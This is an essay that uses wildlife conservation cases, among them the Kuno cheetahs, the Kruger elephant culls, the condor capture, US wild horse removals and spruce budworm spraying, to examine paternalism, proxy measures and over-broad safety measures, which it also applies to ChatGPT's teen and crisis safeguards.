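# When protecting a population conflicts with its autonomy: wildlife conservation and paternalistic AI

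## What protection can override: welfare, agency and autonomy

Conservationists try to keep wild species and their habitats from disappearing, often by counting, feeding, fencing, moving and breeding animals, which sometimes resist. In March 2023, forest officials in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh released a male cheetah, Oban, into Kuno National Park, about six months after flying him in from Namibia. He kept leaving the park. Staff tranquillised him and brought him back early in April and again on 22 April, when he was about 150 km away, according to an official in Deccan Herald's *Cheetah that strayed out of Kuno National Park rescued before entering UP*. They then shut him in a large enclosure. In the newspaper Udayavani (2023), the official explained that Oban kept going onto non-forest land and that the enclosure would stop this from affecting other work there.

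AI researchers have reason to study cases like Oban's because people could end up in his position. Companies train AI systems to be helpful, and these systems are overtaking people at more and more tasks. If they come to run much of what people depend on, people will be the weaker party, and the systems looking after them may judge, perhaps correctly, that someone is about to make a mistake. Some writers even propose handover, in which people would deliberately give AI lasting control over humanity's direction. The comparison is imperfect because people can still write the rules for AI, whereas no cheetah had a say in the rules at Kuno. But wildlife managers have spent decades looking after populations that cannot argue with them or replace them, and they have recorded a fair amount of what went wrong.

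### The basic terms

A protective regime is a lasting arrangement in which a more powerful party, the protector, manages a population for the sake of the population's survival or welfare. The protector can be an agency, a state or an AI system. Project Cheetah, the Indian government programme that imported Oban and 19 other cheetahs in 2022 and 2023, is a protective regime. A hiker who rights an upturned tortoise and walks on has not set one up. An override is an act of the protector that goes against what the protected are choosing or trying to do. Darting Oban was an override, but arresting poachers is not, because it doesn't stop an animal from doing anything it is trying to do.

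Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it, but agreement largely ends there. *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications* (Sandler and Palmer, 2025) recounts how conservationists traditionally tied a wild animal's welfare to natural behaviour. On this view, an animal does well if it can survive and breed in its species' usual way, with little human interference. Animal welfare scientists have since moved towards accounts based on feelings and preferences, partly because natural behaviour can be terrible for the animal (males fight, sometimes to the death) and unnatural behaviour can be good for it (captive orangutans can enjoy computer games).

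How bad an enclosure is depends heavily on which account of welfare is right. If welfare is only a matter of feelings, a well-fed cheetah that has stopped minding the fence has lost nothing, but if it includes living as cheetahs live, he has still lost a lot. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2003) takes the second view in her lectures *Beyond the Social Contract*. She argues that animals raised in bad conditions cannot imagine a better life, so they never wish for the one they lack. She cites Martin Seligman's experiments, in which dogs conditioned into helplessness had immense difficulty learning to move voluntarily again.

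Agency is the capacity to shape one's own situation through choice and action. Animals have it in varying degrees, and managers have tended to underrate it. Boston University's *Animal Agency in Wildlife Conservation and Management* summarises a review of 190 wildlife management studies by Émilie Edelblutte, Roopa Krithivasan and Matthew Hayek. They found three common assumptions: that behaviour is rigid and much the same across a species, that wild animals prefer pristine habitat, and that their relations with people hardly matter. Interventions that took too little account of animals' learning and decision-making caused unintended harm. Oban's walks into farmland are hard to reconcile with the assumption about pristine habitat, and some of the elephants that Sri Lankan officials moved into national parks also left them.

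Autonomy is living by one's own choices or, for a group, running its own affairs. It is the hardest of the terms to apply to animals because philosophers who write about people often also require reflection, the ability to step back from a desire and decide whether to act on it. Katz (2025), in *The ethical implications of wild animal suffering for conservation and wildlife management*, cites the philosopher Shelly Kagan's view that reflection, planning and autonomous action set people apart from other animals. Katz answers that none of these capacities separates every human from every animal.

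Animals can easily be autonomous in a thinner sense. A cheetah is autonomous in this sense if it travels, hunts and mates as it chooses, without people redirecting it. Van Dooren, Price and colleagues (2023), in *The ethics of intervening in animal behaviour for conservation*, use "behavioural autonomy" for something close to this: how far people ought to let wild animals behave naturally without interfering. A community of animals can also be autonomous in a thin sense. Members of a herd settle among themselves where to feed and when to move, and the young learn the routes from the old. Outsiders can take over this process while keeping every animal in the herd healthy, which is why autonomy needs a term separate from welfare.

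The thin sense is enough to make an interference an override, but it doesn't settle how wrong the override is. Someone who thinks reflection is what matters will see stopping a cheetah as more like stopping a toddler than like stopping an adult human.

### For its own good, or for someone else's

Paternalism is interfering with someone's choices without their consent, for their own good. Much of what wildlife managers do to animals does not fit this definition, although critics of conservation apply the word to nearly any high-handed treatment.

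In Australia, conservationists train yellow-spotted monitor lizards not to eat cane toads, which are toxic. Van Dooren and colleagues report that the training works far better with live toads. They also describe managers who use fear, discomfort or pain to teach animals to keep away from people. The distress is real, but in some cases it keeps the animals alive. Managers can defend these methods as benefiting the same animals that endure them.

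People who wanted to teach whooping cranes to migrate behind ultralight aircraft developed the technique on sandhill cranes, a different species, and injured and killed some of them. This can't be defended as good for the sandhill cranes, because the benefit went to others. It is sacrifice for the group, as is killing introduced possums to save native birds or confining one animal so that a breeding programme can continue. The group may be the animal's own species, another species, an ecosystem or the people nearby.

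Single acts often mix the two. Garg (2023), in *Cheetah Oban captured from Shivpuri*, reported that when staff first captured Oban, they were worried about the safety of both the cat and the villagers. When they later put him in the enclosure, the stated reason was the smooth running of the park. There was also a paternalistic case for confining him. In August 2024, after a later release, Oban was the only cheetah roaming free at Kuno when officials found him dead with his head in a swollen stream, apparently drowned, according to The Wire's *Another Adult Cheetah Pavan Dies in Kuno* (Pavan was his Indian name). But confinement had not been safe either. Joshi, Klarmann and de Waal (2025), in *Delineating the environmental justice implications of an experimental cheetah introduction project*, point out that four cheetahs died in a fenced enclosure within six months of arriving.

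Sacrifice for the group is probably the more common of the two in conservation. This is an inference from conservation's aims, and a count of interventions might complicate it. According to Sandler and Palmer, conservation has historically set its goals for species, ecological communities and processes. Few regulations deal with the welfare of animals in the wild, and hunting rules mostly aim at a sustainable yield. Managers do attend closely to individuals when a species is so rare that every animal counts, but they do so for the sake of the species.

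Paternalism and sacrifice should be kept apart because they need different evidence. A paternalist has to show that the animal itself is better off, while someone who sacrifices an animal has to show that the group gains and that it is acceptable to use the animal in this way. In *Beyond rhetoric*, Muliya, Mathur and colleagues (2025), staff of the government authority that runs Project Cheetah, offer both kinds of defence. They argue that 25 cubs in two and a half years show that the cheetahs live in a "stress-free, near-natural environment", and that the suffering of particular cheetahs may be an "acceptable, albeit regrettable, cost" of restoring a species or an ecosystem. Either could be true. The danger is in switching between them, using the good of the species to answer any complaint about an animal's suffering and the good care of the animals to answer any doubt about the species.

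How to judge the deaths at Kuno depends largely on how the project is defended. Muliya and colleagues report that adult survival was 70% in the first year (6 deaths among 20) and about 86% in the second (2 among 14), and that mortality stayed below the 50% the planners had anticipated. Joshi and colleagues report 60% survival and compare it with an average of 85% for reintroductions in South Africa. Both papers count the same eight deaths, the first year by year and the second all together. Those deaths may be tolerable if the aim is to found a new population, but they look like a poor record if the project exists for the good of those 20 animals.

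Vets sedated the cheetahs more than 90 times, which raises the same problem. Joshi and colleagues count these sedations as a burden on animals that are prone to stress. Muliya and colleagues answer that they average about two per cheetah per year, for treatment, disease prevention and fitting radio collars. Unlike treatment, which is for the cheetah, the collars are mostly for the project.

### Four views of what a protector may do

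Conservation biology has worked since its founding on the view that species and ecosystems come first. *Just preservation* (Treves, Santiago-Ávila and Lynn, 2019) traces this view to Michael Soulé, who in 1985 took biological diversity to be valuable in itself as an inheritance from evolution. The argument is that every animal dies, usually soon, but extinction is permanent and prevents all later animals of that species from existing. And since predation, hunger and competition are part of how species came to be, a manager who wants that process to continue cannot also try to stop it from harming animals. But some people who value species don't think survival is enough. Van Dooren and colleagues recall that when the California condor was close to extinction, some conservationists thought the species "better dead than bred" because they so disliked what captivity would do to the birds' behaviour.

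Treves and colleagues object that this ethic never worked out what people owe to individual animals, and so lets quite trivial human interests override those of animals as long as populations look unharmed. Nussbaum objects more fundamentally that creatures have entitlements and none is a mere means to the ends of others. In her view, larger numbers therefore have no importance in themselves, and the continuation of a species matters little as a question of justice.

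Muliya and colleagues reply that the critics leave out the other animals that a restored ecosystem would support. They also note that cheetahs had reportedly vanished from the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal by the 1930s, and that people brought them back with animals from Namibia in the 1960s and 1970s. This is a good reply where the benefit has already arrived, but at Kuno the benefit is still a forecast, while the animals are being harmed now. Joshi and colleagues cite projections that a viable population could take 30 to 40 years and an average of 12 imported cheetahs a year.

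**Compassionate conservation** aims to protect species but limits what managers may do to individual animals. Sandler and Palmer compare this limit to informed consent in medicine, where researchers pursue knowledge but may not experiment on people who have not agreed. The mild form calls for using whichever effective method causes the least suffering, such as traps that kill quickly instead of slow poisons. Critics say conservationists were already doing this. The strong form rules out killing animals for conservation goals.

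The strong form is hard to defend in places like New Zealand, where the native animals evolved without mammalian predators and introduced possums eat the eggs of native birds. If nobody kills the possums, birds die. Katz makes a related charge of inconsistency: people who object out of compassion when a manager poisons an animal, but not when one slowly starves, seem to care more about who caused the harm than about the animal.

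Compassionate conservationists can answer both points by distinguishing between harming and failing to help. Most people accept that distinction between humans. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others. Compassionate conservationists can also look for methods that avoid the choice, such as fertility control. Van Dooren and colleagues discuss spreading misleading scents so that introduced predators learn to ignore the nests of threatened shorebirds. This could spare the predators traps and poison, though it might also lead them to hunt more rabbits. The first answer holds up fairly well ethically but offers little to the birds, for whom a lot depends on whether the gentler methods work over large areas.

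**Sovereign animal communities.** In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka apply ideas from international politics to animals. They regard domesticated animals as fellow citizens, and wild animals as sovereign communities with a claim to their territory and to freedom from foreign rule. A community can be sovereign in this sense without political institutions, but it must be competent at meeting the ordinary challenges of its own life. Wild animals have long found food and raised young without help. On this view, people should not reorganise these communities to raise welfare, for much the same reason that a rich country may not annex a poor one to improve its hospitals.

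Help is still possible, and two tests apply to it. The first is whether the trouble is a catastrophe that the community cannot handle or a normal part of how it lives. The second is whether the community can go on running itself once the help ends. Averting a disaster that would destroy a whole habitat can pass both tests, and so can pulling a single animal out of a hole. Ending predation fails both, because predation is a normal part of these communities and only permanent management could keep it from coming back. By these tests, the wrong done to Oban began in Namibia, before he reached the park he later left.

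The philosopher Oscar Horta disputes the claim that wild animal communities are competent to run their own affairs. Many species produce very large numbers of young, nearly all of which die soon after birth, often painfully. If a human state lost its children at that rate, outsiders would call it a failed state and feel entitled to intervene. Defenders of sovereignty can answer that intervening in nature would mean managing all of it permanently. Sandler and Palmer similarly argue that engineering suffering out of nature would produce something more like a large zoo than an ecosystem. They also note that helping some animals in an ecosystem generally hurts others, and that it is disputed whether most wild lives are as bad as Horta's side believes. These are convincing reasons for people not to intervene at present. They give less support to the idea of sovereignty itself, since a community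 in which most members live for a few days is not obviously running its affairs on their behalf.

**Respectful paternalism.** Nussbaum rejects the choice between ruling animals and leaving them alone, because she thinks humans can no longer leave them alone. In *A Peopled Wilderness*, a 2022 essay in The New York Review of Books, she argues that humans control all land, decide which habitats to spare, and affect even the air and the oceans. African reserves keep poachers out and spray against tsetse flies, and without such work there would be no rhinos or elephants left. People can choose only what kind of stewardship to exercise and how much.

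She thinks paternalism is a real objection to intervening but not a decisive one. She argues that nobody considers a government objectionably paternalistic for providing health insurance or outlawing murder, and that animals too have a claim to protection when their bare survival is at stake. Her best example is a bird sanctuary outside Wellington, where a high barrier keeps out rats, cats and dogs but the birds can fly out whenever they like. She says the birds are free because people control the space. She is much more cautious about intervening in predation, because people know so little about it that large-scale interference would probably end in disaster.

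Sandler and Palmer report the complaint that views like hers deny animals' agency and assume that people know best how wild lives should go. Her essay invites this complaint when it describes a park in Kyrgyzstan that managers have divided into zones for the animals' benefit. She suggests that the animals would choose this arrangement if they could speak, since it best promotes their health and flourishing. But this infers their choice from the protector's own estimate of their welfare, and any protector could defend any enclosure in the same way. Oban, by contrast, actually made a choice, several times. The comparison with health insurance is also imperfect, because citizens, unlike the animals, can vote out a government whose protection they dislike.

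Nussbaum raised this second problem in her 2003 lectures. She argued that contract theories of justice conflate who frames the principles with whom the principles are for. Because animals cannot help frame the principles, and so cannot revise them if they turn out badly, she calls for more restraint with animals than with humans. She thinks protectors should secure a short list of opportunities and let the animals choose whether to use them. Treves and colleagues would add trained human trustees to argue for animals in court. On Nussbaum's approach, the Wellington sanctuary respects its birds because it is open above, so they can leave and nobody has to guess whether they would choose to stay.

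That still leaves conflicts between animals. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Perry Link pointed out that spraying does not support the lives of the tsetse flies, and asked on what grounds one species may gain at another's expense. Nussbaum could exclude the flies if they feel nothing, but she could not exclude the rats outside the fence for that reason.

Her premise also claims more than the facts establish. People affect every habitat, and Undark's *The Case Against Animal Individualism* (2023) cites an estimate that humanity weighs nearly ten times as much as all undomesticated mammals together. But people can affect a place without controlling what happens in it, as the cheetahs of Kuno continue to show. In 2023, The Wire's *Cheetah Ventures Out of Kuno, Authorities Bring It Back* reported that experts called it "impractical" to fetch back every cheetah that left. On 10 November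 2026, another cheetah crossed the Chambal River into neighbouring Rajasthan, where several had gone earlier in the year, and officials from the two states tracked it together, according to Free Press Journal's *Kuno Cheetah KOMG-4 Crosses Chambal, Enters Rajasthan's Karauli*.

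## Deciding whom the protection is for

The cheetah that crossed the Chambal could thrive in Rajasthan and still be a loss to Project Cheetah, which aims to establish a breeding population at Kuno. How we judge that outcome, like the deaths at Kuno, depends on whether the protection is meant to serve individual animals, a population (the members of a species that live in one place) or a whole species. The same act can succeed for one of these and fail for another. *Explicit value trade-offs in conservation* (Lynch, Allen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the grey wolves reintroduced to Yellowstone National Park in 1995. The wolf population grew faster than expected. But the move was hard on the wolves, people killed some of them, and the wolves killed many other animals, often painfully.

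### Elephants above the ceiling

Hunters had eliminated elephants from what is now Kruger National Park, in South Africa, by 1900. Elephants returned over the next half-century, and managers began to worry that the animals would strip the park of its trees and so drive out other species. Whyte's *Ecological basis of the new elephant management policy for Kruger National Park* (2004) reports that from 1967 to 1994 managers aimed to keep the herd at around 7,000, letting it vary between 6,000 and 8,500. Each year, staff counted the elephants from the air and set a quota for killing. National Geographic's *Desperate measure* (2008) puts the total killed at 14,562. That is about 520 a year, roughly as many as the herd added by breeding.

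The case for a ceiling was reasonable. Elephants behind a fence cannot move on when they have eaten the best of the food, and vultures and eagles nest in the large trees that elephants push over. Whyte, who was the park's elephant specialist, also points out that keeping a larger population stable takes more killing. If elephants increase by 7% a year, a manager has to remove 490 a year to stay at 7,000, but 980 a year to stay at 14,000. So someone sure that culling would eventually be necessary could argue that starting early would mean killing fewer elephants.

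Much less evidence supported the number itself. *The management dilemma* (Henley and Cook, 2019) reports that the culls aimed for one elephant per square mile. A Daily Maverick article calls the 7,000 a "thumb-suck", South African slang for a guess, and Africa Geographic's outline of the park's later policy describes such limits as resting on "subjective opinion". Henley and Cook add that managers usually based their idea of a healthy savanna on colonial records. Those records date from a time when hunters had nearly wiped out South Africa's elephants and a cattle plague had killed many of the smaller animals that eat tree seedlings. The managers may have been trying to preserve a landscape that existed only because elephants were scarce.

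The culls held the herd near the ceiling but did little for the trees. Whyte reports that some plant species kept declining even at 7,000 elephants. Henley and Cook describe a 300-hectare enclosure that managers fenced off for roan antelope when the culling began, which lets researchers compare the land on either side of the fence. Outside the enclosure, large marula trees continued to disappear through years of culling. The share of marulas that died did not directly track the number of elephants, and fire and seedling-eating impala also mattered. Henley and Cook conclude that culling only slowed the deaths of some species.

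The culls failed the elephants that died. Whyte told National Geographic that watching the culls was "extraordinarily traumatic", and some of the orphaned young later behaved abnormally. The survivors may have benefited slightly. In *Elephant population growth in Kruger National Park, South Africa*, Ferreira, Greaver and Simms (2017) estimate that 1.5% of elephants died each year during the culling years, a figure that must exclude those culled, and 1.8% after culling ended. They warn that the two estimates come from different methods. Even if the difference is real, it is tiny compared with the share of elephants culled, about one in fourteen every year.

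In late 1994 an animal rights group challenged the culling of elephants in Kruger National Park. A public debate followed in May 1995, and South African National Parks, which runs Kruger, suspended culling while it reviewed the policy. *Ecological Thresholds in the Savanna Landscape* attributes the decision to growing public pressure and a lack of definitive evidence about how the elephants were affecting the park.

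The agency later tried to change where elephants went by cutting the number of working boreholes from 365 to 41, so that elephants, with water in fewer places, would leave some areas alone for longer. Ferreira and colleagues counted at least 17,086 elephants in 2015. They estimated annual growth since 2003 at 4.2%, down from 6.5% in the culling years, but their range of 1.1% to 7.3% means growth may not have slowed. The government made culling a legal option again in 2008 (Travers, 2008, *SA to Lift Moratorium on Elephant Culling*). Six years later, an ecologist at the parks agency ruled it out as a way of controlling Kruger's numbers (O'Hara, 2014, *Natural ruses rule out culling for elephants*). The argument has since resumed in the private reserves that share an unfenced border with the park.

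### The last wild condors

Putting the species first worked much better for the California condor. By 1982 only 22 were left, largely because people shot them and they ate carcasses containing fragments of lead ammunition. Biologists had started to take eggs and chicks to zoos, but they meant to keep a flock in the wild. Then six of the 15 wild birds vanished over the winter of 1984–85, leaving one breeding pair. The US Fish and Wildlife Service decided to catch the rest. The National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, sued to stop it and lost on appeal in 1986. On 19 April 1987, trappers caught the last wild condor, a male known as AC-9, which left all 27 surviving condors in captivity.

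Supporters of capture argued that the wild birds were dying faster than they could breed, and that nobody knew how to stop the deaths in time. Every adult also carried genes that the small captive group needed. A condor usually lays another egg if someone takes the first, so a zoo could raise chicks much faster than a wild pair.

The opponents wanted different things. Audubon wanted to leave a few birds free, partly so that zoo-raised condors would later have experienced birds to learn from, and partly because it feared officials would stop protecting the habitat once no condors lived there. David Brower, the founder of Friends of the Earth, thought a condor was mostly the place it lived in, so a caged one was hardly a condor. He and his allies would rather have protected the habitat and, if that failed, let the species go extinct in the wild, which they called "death with dignity". They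 could also point to a chick that had died in 1980 while biologists were handling it.

Capture almost certainly saved the condors from extinction, because the wild flock was down to nine birds with one breeding pair. Zoos began releasing condors in 1992, and by the mid-2020s there were more than 500, over 300 of them flying free. Some now raise chicks in the wild, although people still trap them to treat lead poisoning.

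These numbers are not evidence against Brower's view, since he had never claimed that survival was the point. But "death with dignity" is an odd phrase to use about a species, because it comes from medicine, where a dying patient chooses for herself. The condors had chosen nothing, and the wild ones were dying one at a time, some of them without dignity, from lead poisoning. Any dignity belonged to the species, or to people's idea of it, and not to the individual birds.

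Capturing the condors also made use of individuals. AC-9 spent 15 years in captivity so that there would be other condors, and his keepers released him in 2002. They released AC-8, the last wild female, in 2000, and a hunter shot her three years later. Still, both birds might well have died in the 1980s if they had stayed in the wild. I think the condor programme is easier to defend than the Kruger culls mainly because whatever was wiping out the species was also killing individual birds, so capture could help protect both.

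### Free-roaming horses in holding

For wild horses in the United States, the interests of the herd and of the individual horse have diverged. Congress declared in 1971 that wild free-roaming horses and burros (donkeys) "shall be protected from capture, branding, harassment, or death", and the declaration is still in the U.S. Code. But the same law, as later amended, authorises the Bureau of Land Management, a federal agency, to remove "excess" animals from public land. According to the Bureau's *Program Data*, 61,523 horses and 23,943 burros were on the range in March 2026, while 53,773 horses and 4,252 burros were in holding facilities that May. Nearly half of the horses protected by the law therefore no longer roam free.

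The Bureau of Land Management argues for removing wild horses partly for the horses' own sake. They have almost no natural predators, and a herd can double in about four years. The Bureau argues that on dry land this growth damages the range and puts horses at risk of starvation and thirst. In October 2026 it planned to remove horses from Riddle Mountain in Oregon after drought and a wildfire, and its *2026 Riddle Mountain Emergency Wild Horse Gather* describes the operation as a rescue. If those horses were about to run out of food and water, that is a good paternalistic reason to capture them.

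Most of the "excess", however, depends on the Bureau's ceiling of 25,592 animals, the most it thinks can thrive in balance with other uses of the land, including grazing by privately owned livestock. That allows about one horse or burro per thousand acres on the 25.5 million acres under management. A horse can therefore be healthy, well fed and still in excess. Removing it may help native plants, other wildlife or a rancher, but is hard to describe as being for the horse's own good.

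Holding is not obviously cruel, since the horses get food and veterinary care, and Bureau of Land Management policy forbids selling them for slaughter. But the Bureau's *Wild Horse and Burro Off-Range Facilities Report* (2026) lists many pastures as either "Mares" or "Geldings" (castrated males). The horses in these pastures have lost their mixed-sex bands and any chance to breed. In January 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the Bureau's approval of another large holding facility in Nevada, finding that the plan complied with the law protecting the horses (Wallace, 2026, *Appeals court approves Nevada wild horse corral*).

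Whether removals work for the range is disputed. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the number of animals on the range fell by 23% between 2020 and 2025, from 95,114 to 73,130, partly because of removals. A year later it was back up to 85,466. The advocacy group Return to Freedom points out in *BLM wild horse and burro population estimate climbs; 14,378 to be captured* that this is within 723 animals of the figure five years earlier, despite more than 63,000 removals. The Bureau can fairly answer that there would be far more horses without those removals. But of the $153 million it spent on the programme in 2024, $101 million went on holding captured animals, and in 2025 it gave only 921 fertility treatments while removing 7,853 animals. It says darting is impractical for most herds because the horses avoid people and the areas are so large. The round-ups continue, with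 another starting in northern Nevada on 14 November 2026, according to Western Livestock Journal's *BLM gathers northern Nevada horses* (2026).

### Writing down the values first

Lynch and colleagues think disputes like this one get worse when managers leave their values unstated, because people who disagree about what matters end up attacking the science. They recommend structured decision-making, an established method in which people state what they want, and how much they want it, before they act.

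For the horses, the process would start by defining the decision. The Bureau makes it, the law requires the Bureau both to protect horses and to remove excess ones, and slaughter is not an option. The people with a stake would then list their objectives and agree on a way to measure each. Ranchers might want grass for cattle, ecologists might want native plants to recover, and horse advocates might want bands left together on the range.

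"Horse welfare" is too vague to go on that list. Lynch and colleagues would have the group define its limits (whether it covers thirst in a natural drought or only harm that people cause), its scope (whether it includes other species at the same waterholes) and its timescale. The timescale alone can reverse a decision, because a round-up frightens and sometimes injures horses now but may prevent starvation in five years.

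Next the group lists options, such as removal, contraception, both, or leaving the herd alone, and estimates how each would affect every objective. *PopEquus* (2023) describes a website that simulates such options and compares their costs and how much the animals would be handled. In its simulations, longer-lasting contraceptives saved more money than shorter-lasting ones.

Finally, the group decides how much each objective counts. In an invented example, removal scores 8 out of 10 for the range and 3 for the horses' freedom, while contraception scores 5 and 7. If the two objectives count equally, contraception wins by 6 to 5.5. If the range counts for three-quarters of the total, removal wins by 6.75 to 5.5. Both sides can accept every forecast and still disagree, but they can now see that their disagreement is about how much each objective should count.

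*Multi-objective modeling as a decision-support tool for free-roaming horse management* (2022) notes that decisions about managing horses still meet resistance, possibly because they do not openly account for what different groups want. The best-scoring plan for most starting herd sizes combined regular removals with two doses of a long-acting contraceptive for half of the eligible mares. More frequent contraception did better for herds already within their target size.

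As Lynch and colleagues acknowledge, the method does not produce a right answer, because the result depends on the weights and on who sets them. Treves and colleagues make a more basic objection, that processes run by stakeholders disadvantage anyone who is absent or has no voice. If the people who speak for horses are in a minority, a horse's interest in staying with its band may get a weight close to zero, and the final score will still look objective. But the low weight will at least be written down, so a critic or a court can find it.

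### Safeguards for a few, applied to everyone

AI companies face a similar choice when a product that is harmless for most people is dangerous for some. In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself after months of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and in August his parents sued the company. In early September OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which take longer to answer and which it considered better at following safety guidelines. Two weeks later its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in an essay called *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that the company would also use software to estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT, and would give anyone whose age was unclear the version for under-18s.

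OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. The software uses signals such as how long an account has existed and what time of day its owner is active. Adults misclassified as teenagers can regain full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company.

OpenAI had strong reasons to apply these safeguards broadly. Teenagers can lie about their age, and someone in a crisis may not switch on a protective setting. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people.

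Many users objected anyway. In late September 2025 they noticed that ChatGPT was switching them mid-conversation from GPT-4o, which some had grown attached to, to a different model. OpenAI explained that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the model if asked. Subscribers complained that they had paid for one model and were getting another, that they could not turn the switching off, and that harmless emotional messages triggered it. Others disliked having to prove their age to a company to be treated as adults. In October Altman conceded that ChatGPT's mental health restrictions had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems.

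Some of this is hard to avoid when the people at risk are rare. If a detector caught 90% of the users in that 0.15% and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else, then out of 10,000 users it would correctly flag about 14 and wrongly flag about 100. About seven of every eight people it flagged would not be in danger. That may be acceptable if they only get a slower, more careful answer, but it is harder to justify if they lose access or have to hand over a photograph of their face. The safeguard isn't really paternalism for the users it wrongly flags, because it burdens them for somebody else's good. Kruger's managers did this to their elephants in a much more severe form.

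In his essay, Altman did part of what Lynch and colleagues recommend. He admitted that safety, freedom and privacy conflict, and he ranked safety first for teenagers. He did not say how many misjudged adults OpenAI would accept for each teenager protected, and most of the argument is about that ratio.

OpenAI also reported in October 2025 that an updated model gave unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations 65% to 80% less often. That is an improvement, but the quality of answers is only a proxy for users' welfare, and it could rise without helping anyone. For example, a user in distress might find the new model cold and turn to a less careful chatbot. If a protection program's aggregate figures improve but nobody can name a protected individual who is better off, the people running it have probably lost track of whom it is for.

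This is hard to apply literally to prevention, since nobody knows which drivers would have died without a seat-belt law. But researchers can compare crashes with and without seat belts and talk to survivors. OpenAI could likewise ask consenting users, including some it had rerouted and some it had not, how they were doing a month later.

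## Choosing what to measure

If OpenAI asked users how they were doing a month later, it would get a number and then have to decide how far to trust it. Every protector has this problem, because nobody can watch every animal in a large park or read every conversation. Protectors instead rely on a proxy measure, something they can count in place of what they care about, such as a head count in place of flourishing. Unlike a manager's impressions, these numbers can reveal a decline too slow for anyone to notice from one year to the next, and outsiders can use them to check what the manager says.

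A measure can become less reliable once people act on it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put the idea, now known as Goodhart's law, more simply: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone lying. Suppose ranger stations report how many antelope they see along a fixed route. A day spent removing snares saves two antelope and adds one to the count. A day spent putting out salt near the route saves none but adds five to the count, because antelope come to lick the salt. A station that spends eight days a month on snares and two on salt adds 18 to its count and saves 16 antelope. A station with half the staff and the same division of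 time adds nine and saves eight. So far, the count is a good guide to which station does more for antelope. Then the ministry ties budgets to the count, and the first station moves all ten days to salt. It now adds 50 to its count and saves no antelope, though its rangers may honestly believe that the salt is working.

### Command and control

Managers can also do damage while hitting a target that nobody has gamed. The ecologists Holling and Meffe (1996) describe this in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*. An agency that wants a steady supply of something, such as timber, holds one part of a natural system steady. This usually works at first, but the system then varies less than it used to, and they argue that this makes it less resilient. Holling and Sundstrom (2015), in *Adaptive Management, a Personal History*, define resilience as the ability to go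 through a disturbance, reorganise, and still keep the same basic structure and ways of functioning.

The agency also changes. Because the original problem seems solved, it cuts research and monitoring and concentrates on making its control more efficient. Businesses invest on the assumption that the control will last, and press for more of it. When the system eventually does something unexpected, few people at the agency understand why, and the agency responds by tightening its control.

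Holling had been studying an example since the 1970s, the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that eats the needles of conifers in eastern Canada. *A Case Study of Forest Ecosystem Pest Management* (Holling, Dantzig and colleagues, 1975) reports that the budworm has broken out periodically for centuries and that a single outbreak can kill much of the mature softwood in the affected area. New Brunswick, which depended heavily on forestry, began an extensive insecticide spraying programme in 1951. *Lessons for ecological policy design* (Clark, Jones and Holling) describes the conflict as a competition between people and an insect for the same trees.

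The spraying kept a great many trees alive, but it also left the forest prone to outbreaks. While a forest is young, birds and other predators eat enough caterpillars to keep budworm numbers low. As the trees mature they carry more needles, which gives the budworm more food and the birds more foliage to search. A bird can eat only so much in a day, so eventually the predators can't keep up and the budworm multiplies very fast. It kills many of the mature trees, runs out of food and crashes, and saplings take over. Spraying killed caterpillars but left the mature foliage standing, so the conditions for an outbreak persisted over a larger area than before. The province could not easily stop spraying, and a jump in the price of insecticide, or a ban on it, could now set off the outbreak that the spraying had been holding back.

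Anyone tracking only the number of dead trees would have thought things were going well. The amount of mature foliage would have been a better warning.

New Brunswick did not go through all the later stages that Holling and Meffe describe. Holling and Sundstrom report that Gordon Baskerville, who had worked on Holling's project, led managers there in running experiments and overhauling how they monitored the forest. Holling is describing his own work, so the account may be generous, but he also reports that a similar effort in the Florida Everglades failed because no leader could survive the politics between four levels of government. He recommends adaptive management, which treats each policy partly as an experiment so that managers keep learning about the system while they use it. Holling and Meffe also propose a "Golden Rule" of preserving the critical types and ranges of natural variation.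 This is sensible advice, but a manager has to know which variation is critical, and in New Brunswick it included the outbreaks everyone wanted to prevent.

### What would count against the theory

Stories like the budworm's are persuasive, but in hindsight someone could tell the story of almost any failure this way. In *The pathology of command and control*, Cox (2016) tries to make the theory precise enough to test. He combines Holling and Meffe's paper with work by James Scott and James Acheson on how centralised management fails, and lays out the proposed causal steps.

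The process begins when a central authority, advised by experts who believe strongly in planning, takes charge of a system nobody understands well and of local people who have little power. The experts offer a technical fix. It may fail because managers apply the same rules everywhere, including places they don't suit. It may also fail because managers simplify the system to one or two outputs they can measure, and neglect or suppress the rest, which those outputs depend on. Holling and Meffe emphasise this second cause.

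Managers may then get locked into treating each new symptom rather than its cause. Cox takes an example from Scott's history of German forestry. Foresters who had planted a single species of conifer for timber lost the hollow trees where owls and woodpeckers nested. They kept planting a single species, but put up nest boxes, raised ant colonies for schoolchildren to look after, and reintroduced spiders.

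Cox treats each step as a separate prediction, so a case can count against one part of the theory without counting against the others. If an agency holds one variable steady for decades and the rest of the system does as well as before, that is evidence against the claim about neglected parts. Cox gives a good reason to expect some cases like this. A species needs its habitat, so an agency that manages for the species may protect the habitat too, and much of the US Endangered Species Act relies on this. Evidence that local groups fail in the same way would weaken the case against central authority in particular. Cox cites irrigators in Colorado and fishers in the Dominican Republic as communities that can also choose technical fixes over fundamental solutions.

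Cox's definition of command and control is a weak point because it requires a "problematically large degree" of central control. If control only counts once it has caused problems, no success could refute the theory. A fair test would classify protective regimes by how they operate before looking at their results, and it would include the successful ones. Kruger's elephant ceiling fits the theory, since trees kept dying while the herd stayed near its target, but the rescue of the kākāpō fits less well.

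### Extra food and missing daughters

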